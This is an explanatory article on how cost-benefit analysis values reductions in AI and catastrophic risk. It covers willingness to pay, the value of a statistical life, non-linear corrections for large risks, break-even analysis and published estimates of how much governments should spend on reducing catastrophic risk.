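# Valuing reductions in AI risk in cost-benefit analysis: constant values, non-linear values and what the public would pay

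## What it means to put a money value on a reduction in risk

Cost-benefit analysis compares courses of action by adding up, in money, the gains and losses each would bring to everyone it affects. The French engineer Jules Dupuit set out the core idea in the 1840s, proposing to measure the worth of a bridge or road by what its users would be willing to pay for it. Governments now use the method routinely. US presidents have required or encouraged it by executive order since the early 1980s, according to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and federal agencies must carry out a formal analysis of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more. British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they plan significant public spending.

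Cost-benefit analysis can also inform decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether to release a powerful model, with which safeguards, and how much to spend on lowering the chance that it does great harm. The price that analysts attach to a reduction in risk is harder to apply to these decisions, because economists worked it out for small risks that kill people one at a time. Some risks from AI may be large and kill many people at once.

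### Options, net benefits and the compensation test

An analyst begins with a list of options, including changing nothing. HM Treasury calls this option "business as usual" and has analysts keep it on the shortlist even when it fails to meet the objectives, because it is the benchmark for the rest. For each other option, the analyst estimates the costs and benefits relative to the benchmark, converts them to money, discounts those that arrive later, and subtracts the costs from the benefits to get the net benefit. The basic rule is to prefer the option with the largest net benefit. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), a since-revoked set of instructions from the White House budget office, quotes Executive Order 12866, which tells agencies to select the approaches that "maximize net benefits".

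The ratio of benefits to costs is a poorer guide than the net benefit, because it changes depending on whether an analyst counts an increase in harm as a cost or as a negative benefit. The net benefit is the same either way. This matters for an AI release, where an analyst could count added risk as either.

Adding up gains and losses across people needs some justification, since the winners and losers are usually different people. The usual justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test. EPA (2024), in the appendix on economic theory to its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, says a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and if the losers could not pay the winners to give up the change and still be as well off as the change would leave them. The winners don't actually have to compensate anyone, so a policy can pass the test and leave many people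 worse off. EPA therefore treats fairness as a separate matter for the government to judge.

EPA (2024) warns in its chapter on benefits that leaving a benefit unquantified effectively gives it a weight of zero, and that zero is usually not the best estimate even when the evidence is very uncertain. EPA has not always followed this advice. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes a recent proposal to relax controls on commercial sterilization plants, for which the agency estimated the industry's savings but declined to quantify the health benefits lost through greater exposure to ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen. An analysis of an AI model could easily do the same, with revenue included in the table of costs and benefits and the chance of disaster mentioned only in the text.

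### Willingness to pay, willingness to accept and the value of a statistical life

Safety has no market price, so economists value it by what people would give up for it. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a stated increase in risk. WTP therefore assumes the person starts in the riskier state, while WTA assumes they start in the safer one.

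Economists generally expect the gap between WTP and WTA to be negligible when the sums are small relative to a household's wealth and the good has substitutes, and EPA uses "WTP" for both. Treating them as the same is less safe for a large risk, because WTP is limited by how much money a person can raise, while WTA has no such limit. Someone might refuse to accept a high chance of death for any sum. Choosing between the two measures also implies a view about rights. If people have a right to their present level of safety, a developer who proposes to lower it should think in terms of WTA.

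The value of a statistical life (VSL) is WTP for a small reduction in the chance of death, divided by the size of that reduction. EPA explains it with a group of 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 on average to cut the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group, that cut means one fewer death on average. The group would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, to avert it. The same figure comes out for a single person:

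VSL = WTP ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

A regulation that achieved this reduction at a cost of $8 million would have a net benefit of $2 million, but at a cost of $12 million it would fail the cost-benefit test.

The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people. The $10 million in the example is a rate for valuing small reductions in risk, not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* describes the VSL as a value per unit of risk "for small changes in risk levels", and EPA puts the reductions from its own rules at up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The agency has proposed replacing the term with a value per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the example that value is $10, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged but is less likely to be mistaken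 for the price of a human being.

Constant-value (linear) valuation gives each unit of risk reduction the same value, regardless of the baseline risk (the probability of harm before the measure is introduced), the size of the reduction or the number of people killed together. In practice, the analyst multiplies the expected number of deaths averted by a single value of a statistical life (VSL). Non-linear valuation lets the value of the next unit depend on these factors.

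### Utility and its curvature

The concept of WTP is based on utility, a number that represents how well off a person is. A utility function gives that number for each level of consumption, meaning what the person spends on goods and services. Economists nearly always assume diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before. HM Treasury gives the example that an extra £1,000 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one.

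How fast the benefit falls is the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma). The most common formula, for consumption c, is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ln c, when γ = 1

and in both cases the utility of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ). Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because a person with such a function would give up the same fraction of consumption to escape a given percentage gamble whether rich or poor. With γ = 0 the function is a straight line. With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year is as good as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through, which becomes important once the prize on offer is a very much richer future.

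The table shows the value of one more dollar to someone who consumes half as much as a typical person and to someone who consumes twice as much, relative to its value to a typical person.

| γ | Half the typical consumption | Twice the typical consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

There is no settled value for γ. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0 for its discount rate, but HM Treasury uses 1.3 when weighting gains to richer and poorer households. The standard British discount rate of 3.5% is 1.5% for time preference plus γ times an expected 2% annual growth in consumption per person. The rate would be 4.1% if γ were 1.3, and 4.5% if it were 1.5. HM Treasury leaves out the growth term for effects on life and health and discounts them at 1.5%, reasoning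 that an extra year of life does not lose utility as people get richer.

The formula sets utility to zero at one unit of consumption. This is arbitrary but harmless as long as everyone in the comparison stays alive. If some outcomes involve death, the analyst also has to specify how much better it is to be alive at a given level of consumption than to be dead, which the formula does not determine.

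### Four relationships that can be non-linear

People who object that a risk is "not linear", or who call the public "risk-averse", may be referring to any of four relationships, and any one of these can be non-linear while the other three are linear.

The utility of consumption just described concerns money. An analyst who adds up everyone's WTP without weights assumes that a dollar is worth the same to whoever gains or loses it. Economists know this isn't true of people. EPA, discussing how to estimate welfare from an ordinary demand curve, says the assumption of a constant marginal utility of income is "almost never true in reality". Economists still use the unweighted sum, mostly because weighing one person's gain against another's is an ethical judgement they would rather leave to someone else. HM Treasury allows weights but has analysts show the unweighted figures alongside the weighted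 ones.

A single person's WTP may also not rise in proportion to the size of the risk reduction. The constant-value assumption here is that it does, whatever the baseline risk. This cannot hold for large reductions. At $100 for each 1-in-100,000 reduction, a person would have to pay $1 million to remove a 1-in-10 chance of death, which is more than most people have. The VSL is a marginal value, the price of the next small unit of risk reduction. Total WTP is the sum of the marginal values of all the units, which can differ from one unit to the next.

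EPA accepts that willingness to pay (WTP) for environmental quality can be non-linear and warns that valuing measures separately can therefore overstate their combined benefits. Suppose a person would pay $50 for either of two safety measures alone, but only $40 for the second once the first is in place. If two agencies each value their own measure from today's baseline, they will claim a total of $100 in benefits, although the person would pay only $90 for both measures.

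A constant-value analyst also assumes that only the expected number of deaths matters, however many people die in one event, so one disaster that kills a million people is as bad as a million separate accidents that kill one each. Catastrophe aversion means counting the single disaster as worse. It concerns how society values events of different sizes, so it can exist even if each person's WTP is strictly proportional to their own risk. The public could still want the government to spend more on preventing one crash that kills fifty people than on preventing fifty crashes that kill one each. EPA (2024), in the guidelines' appendix on mortality risk, lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight dimensions that shape how people perceive risks, and acknowledges that applying a VSL from one category to another may introduce bias. It makes no numerical correction in its main estimates because its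 scientific advisers found that the evidence supported adjustments only for the timing of a risk, which does not show that the right adjustment for catastrophes is zero.

The last relationship is between a probability and the weight that people give it. A constant-value analyst assumes that each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. This is the expected-value calculation in HM Treasury's guidance, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds up the products. People often depart from it, for instance by paying a premium to eliminate a risk. Even if people did weight outcomes this way, the expected value would be wrong if the analyst left out rare, extreme outcomes. HM Treasury cautions that confidence intervals and 90th-percentile estimates often do not adequately capture such outcomes, and gives a pandemic as an example.

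Several of these effects can produce the same pattern in the data, so they are easy to confuse. For example, a person might pay $100 to halve a 1-in-1,000 risk of death and $300 to remove it, although proportionality would put the larger sum at $200. A tight budget cannot explain the excess, because it would hold the larger payment down. Catastrophe aversion cannot explain it either, because only one life is at stake. Extra weight on certainty could explain it, but an analyst might reasonably be more hesitant to build that into public policy than a real limit on what people can afford.

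### Why the order of the options may depend on this

A developer with a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) can release it at once, release it in stages, hold it back for more testing, or not release it. A regulator may face the same options. The constant-value assumptions matter in practice if they change which option ranks highest.

In an example with invented numbers, immediate release brings $30 billion in benefits and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills a million people. Staged release brings $15 billion and cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, the 1,000 expected deaths from immediate release are valued at $10 billion and the 100 from staged release at $1 billion. Immediate release therefore has the higher net benefit, at $20 billion compared with $14 billion.

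If the public instead counts each death in a million-death disaster as three times as bad as a separate death, the value of immediate release falls to zero and that of staged release falls to $12 billion. The ranking reverses at a multiplier of about 1.7, which HM Treasury would call a switching value. If the public holds the higher valuation, an analyst who uses a constant value has misranked the options, meaning that their order differs from the one the affected public's own valuations would give.

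Staged release can also win without catastrophe aversion. If the multiplier is 1 again, but all the benefits go to people with twice the median income while the risk falls on people at the median, then each dollar of benefit counts for about 41 cents, using HM Treasury's value of 1.3 for γ. Staged release then wins by roughly $5 billion to $2 billion.

Many decisions would stay the same under any of these changes. If the staged release earned as much as the immediate one at a tenth of the risk, it would be the better choice under every valuation that counts deaths as a cost, so the analyst wouldn't need to choose between valuations.

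## Pricing a risk reduction with a constant value per life

With a constant value per life, pricing a risk reduction is mostly multiplication. The hard part is estimating the change in probability, which for AI risks is usually the input with the least evidence.

### The calculation in order

Suppose a developer is considering spending $70 million today on a monitoring system that would make it harder for criminals to use its AI model to attack water utilities. All figures here are invented.

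1. Describe the harm, the people it would reach and the period in question. Here it is a successful attack, within the next few years, on utilities that serve 20 million people.
2. Estimate the change in its probability. The developer thinks monitoring would lower the chance from 3% to 2%, a cut of 1 percentage point. The comparison is with what would happen otherwise, so if attackers could simply switch to a rival's model, the cut is smaller.
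3. Multiply by the number of people exposed and by each one's chance of dying if the event happens. At 1 in 50,000, an attack would kill 400 people, so monitoring averts 4 deaths on average.
4. Multiply by the VSL. At $10 million, the 4 deaths come to $40 million.
5. Add the non-fatal harm. If an attack would cause $6 billion of illness, repairs and lost output, 1% of that is $60 million.
6. Discount. If the attack would come about three years from now, the $100 million total is worth about $92 million today at a rate of 3%.
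7. Subtract the cost, which leaves a net benefit of about $22 million.

As a formula:

Net benefit = Δp × (N × f × VSL + H) ÷ (1 + r)^t − C

Here Δp is the reduction in the probability of the event, N the number of people exposed, f the chance that an exposed person dies if it happens, H the non-fatal harm if it happens, r the discount rate, t the number of years until the harm would occur, and C the cost today. When effects fall in several years, the analyst does the calculation for each year and adds up the results.

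The developer would reject the monitoring if it counted only deaths, because $40 million discounted for three years is about $37 million, roughly half the cost. The result is just as sensitive to Δp. If the true reduction is half a percentage point, the benefit falls to $46 million, which is less than the system costs. The baseline risk does not appear in the formula, so going from 3% to 2% has the same value as going from 51% to 50% or from 1% to zero.

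### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

Most American estimates come from wages. Economists compare the pay of workers whose jobs have different death rates, controlling statistically for education, experience, industry and other factors that affect pay. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise identical one, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one additional expected death. Strictly, this measures willingness to accept a risk (WTA) rather than willingness to pay to reduce it (WTP), but for risks this small the difference hardly matters.

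Wage studies have well-known weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and those with few alternatives may take dangerous work for little extra pay. People who choose such jobs may also mind danger less than the average person, in which case their wages understate what others would pay for safety.

Safety purchases are a second source of VSL estimates. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses the example of airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. A buyer who pays $500 for an optional airbag that cuts the chance of dying over the car's life by 1 in 20,000 shows a VSL of at least $10 million. This is a lower bound because the buyer might have been willing to pay more, such as $900. Federal law has required airbags in every new American car since the 1990s, so buying a car with airbags no longer shows how much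 the buyer would pay for the reduction in risk.

The third method is to ask people in surveys how much they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can cover risks that aren't reflected in wages or product prices, including most of the AI risks that worry people, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

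Estimates of the value per life vary with the method and the people sampled. Richer people will pay more for the same reduction in risk, so the value rises as a country gets richer. It may also depend on the kind of death. Shulman and Thornley cite past recommendations from the EPA and the UK Treasury to use a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant, and they suggest doing the same for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague.

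The evidence is also old. EPA's central estimate of $7.4 million, in 2006 dollars, comes from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991, most of them wage studies. The agency updates the number for inflation and income growth, but nobody has rerun the studies.

### The values and rules in force

For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a primary VSL of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to reflect uncertainty. EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services used similar values, about $12.2 million and $12.1 million. The Department of Transportation's value for 2024 is $13.7 million.

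British government departments value a life at about £2 million, or roughly $2.7 million. Much of the fivefold gap between this and the American figure must come from the choice of method and studies, because Americans are not five times as rich as the British. An analyst who treats either number as the value of a life has made a large choice without noticing, and should at least repeat the calculation with the other.

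The general rules for American agencies have changed twice since 2023. In November of that year, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4. The revision lowered the default discount rate to 2% and let agencies account for risk aversion by converting an uncertain benefit or cost into the certain sum that people would consider equally good. President Trump ordered the revision revoked and the 2003 version reinstated in Executive Order 14192 of January 31, 2025. Under the 2003 version, agencies discount at 3% and 7% and generally assume risk neutrality, meaning that a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. An agency can depart from this assumption, for example to give extra weight to catastrophes, if it explains why.

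HM Treasury's *Green Book* differs from the American rules mainly in its discount rates. The Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, so a death averted ten years from now counts for 86% of a death averted today, compared with 74% or 51% at the American rates.

### Catastrophe prevention by ordinary rules

Shulman and Thornley apply these methods to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They aim to show that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, governments should spend far more on reducing these risks than they do now, even if future generations count for nothing. They are arguing partly with longtermists, people who put great weight on how humanity's distant future goes. One longtermist argument for preventing extinction is that extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government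 can't base policy on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade. With a world population under 9 billion, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. On these estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying this way over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

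These inputs are open to dispute. Ord got his figure for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Anyone who expects such systems within a few years would not spread that risk evenly over a century. Some climate researchers doubt that smoke from burning cities would cause the worldwide famine that accounts for most of the estimated deaths from nuclear war. But when the value per life is constant, the baseline risk matters only for checking whether the claimed reduction is believable.

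That claimed reduction is 0.1 percentage points over the decade, about a twentieth of the baseline. Shulman and Thornley expect at least this much from a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The rest of the argument depends on this figure, which they reach by judgement and don't derive. They ask the reader to imagine a very large set of worlds that match ours on the available evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

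The rest is arithmetic:

- A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Over 330 million people, that averts 181,500 deaths.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the deaths averted are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, that becomes $646 billion.
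- The package costs about $320 billion. They round this up to $400 billion and treat all of it as money spent on the first day.

The package therefore passes, with a net benefit of $246 billion. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, exceeds the cost on its own. The authors consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the economist Jones, uses a different model and similarly finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most scenarios.

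The cautious version of the result is sensitive to how the analyst values life. If each year of life is valued at $100,000 instead of using a VSL, the benefit of the 0.1-point cut is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit is about $206 billion and the package fails. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and hasn't been updated for inflation since the 1990s, which seems right. They also believe that many of the individual measures would pass even at that value.

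A more serious objection is that a government can fund some parts of the package and not others, or fund one part at half the level. What matters is therefore the return on the next project, and the average return is a poor guide to that. Suppose the best $100 billion of the spending delivers 0.07 of the 0.1 points, and the other $300 billion delivers 0.03. On the cautious assumptions, the first part is worth about $450 billion and the second about $190 billion. The package as a whole still passes, but the government should fund only the first part, because the second costs more than it is worth.

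The reply is that the headline calculation makes cautious assumptions about the cost, the timing, the VSL, the discount rate and the size of the reduction. With more realistic inputs, the average return is so far above the required threshold that most of the parts should exceed it too. In the example just given, a reduction five times as large would make the benefits of the weaker $300 billion of spending worth nearly $1 trillion. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a high average makes it likely that a given part passes but doesn't show that it does. Showing that requires valuing the parts separately.

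The table shows how much each part would have to reduce the ten-year risk of catastrophe for its benefits to cover its cost. The cost figures come from Shulman and Thornley. The cautious column uses a VSL of $7 million and a 7% discount rate, and the other column uses $11.8 million and 3%.

| Part of the package | Ten-year cost | Reduction needed, cautious values | Reduction needed, central values |
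|---|---|---|---|
| Federal biodefence plan | $176 billion | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Wastewater monitoring for pathogens | $122 billion | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Nuclear risk measures | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Biological measures account for almost 94% of the cost, and separate evidence supports them. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so to achieve that reduction the measures would have to prevent one in five of them. People can debate whether they would by using the historical record, without having to forecast an event that has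 never happened.

There is no such record for AI. AI contributes more than half of the assumed risk of catastrophe and receives about 3% of the money, so its threshold is very low. However, the authors describe their estimates of AI risk as the most speculative of the three.

The case is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has about 69 million people and a VSL of roughly $2.7 million. If it bought the whole $400 billion package alone, the 0.1-point reduction would be worth about $90 billion to Britain, even at the Treasury's low discount rate for health. The package would only just pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.5 points. Most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to foreigners, whom a national analysis usually leaves out. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could split the cost, which would make many more measures worthwhile for each of them.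 They are right about the arithmetic, but international agreements are hard to reach even when every party would gain.

### Break-even analysis

The thresholds in the table are an example of break-even analysis, which means finding how large a risk reduction must be for a measure to pay for itself. An analyst uses it when the reduction cannot be estimated with any confidence. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for Δp gives

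Break-even Δp = C × (1 + r)^t ÷ (N × f × VSL + H)

For the water-utility example, this comes to about 0.77 percentage points. The developer then only has to judge whether the reduction is likely to be larger or smaller than 0.77 points, which is easier than defending an estimate of exactly 1 point.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 calls this approach threshold analysis and recommends it for benefits that an agency cannot quantify. The US Department of Homeland Security has often used it for counter-terrorism rules, since it can estimate the damage from an attack much better than the chance that a rule would prevent one. The damage from an AI incident is likewise much easier to estimate than the chance that a rule would prevent it.

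RAND, an American policy research organization, applied the method to AI in an October 2025 report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. They ask what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. They model their incident scenarios on cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more (Jackson, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026). In March 2026 RAND published a break-even study of a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness, safety and security. According to a summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study tests whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

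The threshold depends heavily on the size of the harm. With all losses measured in today's money, a $10 billion programme must cut the probability of a single $1 trillion incident by at least 1 percentage point to break even. For a $100 billion incident the cut must be at least 10 points, so the programme cannot break even on that harm alone unless the incident was at least 10% likely to begin with. A single $1 billion incident could not justify the spending, even if the programme were certain to prevent it.

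Smaller incidents may happen many times, though. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal feature of complex systems. Each would be far smaller than a national catastrophe, but together they could offset much of the economic gain from AI. If a hundred $1 billion incidents would otherwise occur over the programme's life, the programme would break even by preventing ten of them. People who doubt that AI will ever threaten humanity's survival could support the programme for this reason, and could check after a few years whether it was working.

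A high threshold is more informative than a low one. If a measure needs a reduction larger than the whole baseline risk, the analyst can reject it, at least as a way of reducing that harm. If it needs a reduction of only 1 in 65,000, almost anyone who takes the catastrophe seriously will think it meets the threshold, but nobody can measure whether a programme has an effect that small. The programme might even raise the risk, for instance if research meant to make AI safer also helped developers build more powerful systems sooner, and the formula would not reveal this. Nor can the analyst use the formula to choose between two programmes with tiny thresholds, because the choice depends on how far each one exceeds its threshold, and the analyst used break-even analysis because that was unknown.

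### Why agencies keep a constant value

One reason to use a constant value is simplicity. An agency can apply a single published figure to any rule without commissioning a new survey, and outsiders can check the result. A value that changed with the baseline risk, the number of deaths or the type of event would give interested parties more to lobby over.

A constant value also treats people alike. Willingness to pay rises with income, so if agencies used each group's own valuation, a regulation that protected a rich suburb would be valued more highly than one that saved the same number of people in a poor town. EPA departed from equal treatment in the early 2000s, when it published alternative estimates that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. It dropped them in 2003 after older Americans protested. Equal treatment does have a drawback, since a poor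 community may get, and partly pay for, more safety than it would have bought for itself.

A common value also lets a government compare programmes. If the transport ministry will spend up to $5 million to avert a death and the environment ministry up to $15 million, moving money from environment to transport will save more lives for the same budget. This is a strong argument for using one figure across agencies. It does not justify ignoring the size of the risk, because every agency could apply the same non-linear formula.

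A constant value per life is accurate enough for small risks. Someone who pays $100 for a 1-in-100,000 reduction is hardly any poorer afterwards and will value the next such reduction almost the same. Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation is close to the range where this holds, even though it concerns the death of most of humanity. It values the package at about $2,000 per American over ten years, which many people could pay. Their central estimate values it at about $24,000 per American, children included, or nearly $100,000 for a family of four. The annual change in each person's risk is still only about 1 in 3,600, smaller than some of the reductions EPA deals with, but the bill is large enough for a family's budget to affect what it would actually pay.

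## Why a constant value fails when the change in risk is large

At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. It is also nearly two years of the average American's consumption, which is about $56,000 a year.

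The $10 million figure is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. The error is in applying that rate to a large reduction, as if people would keep paying it after they had run out of money for food.

### The corrected figure

Suppose a person can give up a share x of this year's consumption, c, to remove a risk r of dying at the end of the year. The rest of their life is worth V in utility. At the most they would pay, the utility they lose this year equals the expected utility they save:

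u(c) − u((1 − x)c) = r × V

We can calculate V from the VSL, which equals V divided by the utility of one more dollar, u′(c). Dividing the VSL by annual consumption, c, gives v, the number of years of consumption that a life is worth, so V = v × c × u′(c). With a VSL of $10 million, v is about 180.

When the curvature of utility, γ, is 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, and c × u′(c) is 1/c. The equation reduces to x ÷ (1 − x) = rv, which gives

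x = rv ÷ (1 + rv)

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), it reduces to −ln(1 − x) = rv, which gives

x = 1 − exp(−rv)

Under constant-value pricing, x = rv. The table compares the three for v = 180. The last column shows what people would pay per death averted, which is the payment divided by the risk removed.

| Risk removed | Constant value | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Payment per death averted, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
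| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | $9.8 million |
| 0.1% | 18% | 16% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| 1% | 180% | 83% | 64% | $3.6 million |
| 10% | 1,800% | over 99.9% | 95% | $0.5 million |

With γ = 2, the constant value overstates WTP by a factor of 1 + rv. The error is 2% for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 18% for a risk of 1 in 1,000, the largest that EPA usually deals with. Published VSLs differ by much more than 18%, so the constant value is accurate enough for risks up to about 1 in 1,000. For a risk of 1 in 100, it is almost three times WTP.

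These figures assume that people pay the whole bill in one year. If they can spread it over T years before the risk arrives, then, ignoring discounting, the share they would give up each year with γ = 2 is rv ÷ (T + rv). For a 1% risk and ten years, that is 15% a year, against 18% under the linear rule. The linear rule overstates the value by roughly the linear bill per person per year as a fraction of annual consumption. In Shulman and Thornley's central estimate, the benefit is $24,000 per American. Spread over ten years, that is about 4% of consumption, so the linear rule overstates it by about 4%. If people had to pay it all in the first year, the overstatement would be 43% and the corrected figure about $17,000.

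### Baseline risk and the dead-anyway effect

The size of the reduction isn't the only thing that moves the value of a unit of risk. The baseline matters too, and it works in the opposite direction. *Consumer Perception of Food Safety and Valuation of Statistical Life* gives the standard formula:

VSL = (u_a − u_d) ÷ (p × u_a′ + (1 − p) × u_d′)

Here p is the chance of surviving, u_a is the utility of wealth to someone who lives, and u_d is its utility to someone who dies, who may, for example, care about their heirs. The terms with a prime are the utility of one more dollar in each case. If money is worth nothing to the dead, the formula simplifies to u_a ÷ (p × u_a′). The VSL then rises as the chance of survival falls, and is twice as high at a baseline risk of 50% as at a risk near zero.

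The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser named this the "dead-anyway" effect. People who will probably die have little use for the money they keep, so they are more willing to spend it. Zeckhauser's example was Russian roulette, where a player with no heirs should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none. Removing the fourth bullet raises the chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6, so the player could give up a third of the utility of their wealth and break even. Removing the only bullet raises it from 5/6 to 1, so the player could give up only a sixth. Most people say they would pay more to remove the only bullet, presumably because certainty appeals to them.

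For most estimates of AI risk, the effect of baseline risk on the VSL is small. A 1% baseline raises the VSL by 1% and a 10% baseline raises it by 11%, which hardly offsets the shrinkage in the table. The formulas behind the table leave the effect out because they assume that people consume this year's income before they learn whether they will survive. Unless the risk is of extinction, which would leave no heirs, there is also a case for ignoring the effect in public decisions, because a dead person's money passes to someone else and society doesn't lose it.

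### What people would have to be paid

The same method gives willingness to accept (WTA). Let y be the extra consumption this year, as a share of c, that would exactly compensate a person for bearing an added risk r. Then y = exp(rv) − 1 with log utility, and y = rv ÷ (1 − rv) with γ = 2.

For a risk of 0.1% and γ = 2, WTP is 15% of a year's consumption and WTA is 22%. The gap widens quickly as the risk grows. At 1%, a person with log utility would pay 83% of a year's consumption to remove the risk but would want about five extra years' worth to accept it. With γ = 2, no payment this year can compensate for a risk above 1/180 (0.56%), because utility has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption for a year cannot make up the expected loss. Spreading the compensation over ten years raises that limit to about 5.6%.

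A constant value overstates what people would pay to remove a large risk and understates the compensation they would demand to accept one. If willingness to accept (WTA) is the right measure for a company that wants to release a dangerous model, the linear figure is already too low, and the table's downward correction increases the error.

### Large risks in the COVID-19 pandemic

Economists faced this problem in practice during COVID-19. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, asks whether $1 trillion, the product of 100,000 deaths and a $10 million VSL, is too much to pay to prevent those deaths. He says it may be, because the reductions in risk are too large for a marginal value, the people at risk were mostly old and so had fewer years to gain, and the pandemic had made people poorer. But people may pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, catastrophic or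 poorly understood.

The first reason makes little difference for the average American. 100,000 deaths among 330 million people is a risk of 0.03% each, and the formula for γ = 2 lowers the value by only about 5% at that risk. It matters much more for people whose own risk was several per cent, and for policies that would have prevented many more deaths.

Analysts handled this differently. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* lowers the VSL because the changes in risk it models approach 1% in a single year. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* uses a constant VSL of $11.3 million, though it notes that most Americans faced a larger risk than the people in many VSL studies. Robert Hall, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow estimated that society would be willing to pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a 0.44% mortality rate. The formula above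 gives 44% for a life worth 180 years of consumption. Their figure is lower largely because they accounted for how few years most of the victims had left to live.

Analysts now have better tools for routine use. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions*, by Cardoso and Dahis, derives expressions that public health analysts can use instead of multiplying VSL by deaths averted. *The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*, by Chang, Stevens and colleagues for the World Bank, applies declining values to deaths around the world.

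### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

How much to spend depends on what the money achieves as well as on WTP, and Jones's model adds this. One representative person stands for the whole country. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and until then the country spends a share s of GDP each year on lowering the chance that it does. Jones's mitigation function, rearranged to show total spending, is

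δ(s) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. The exponent sT is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

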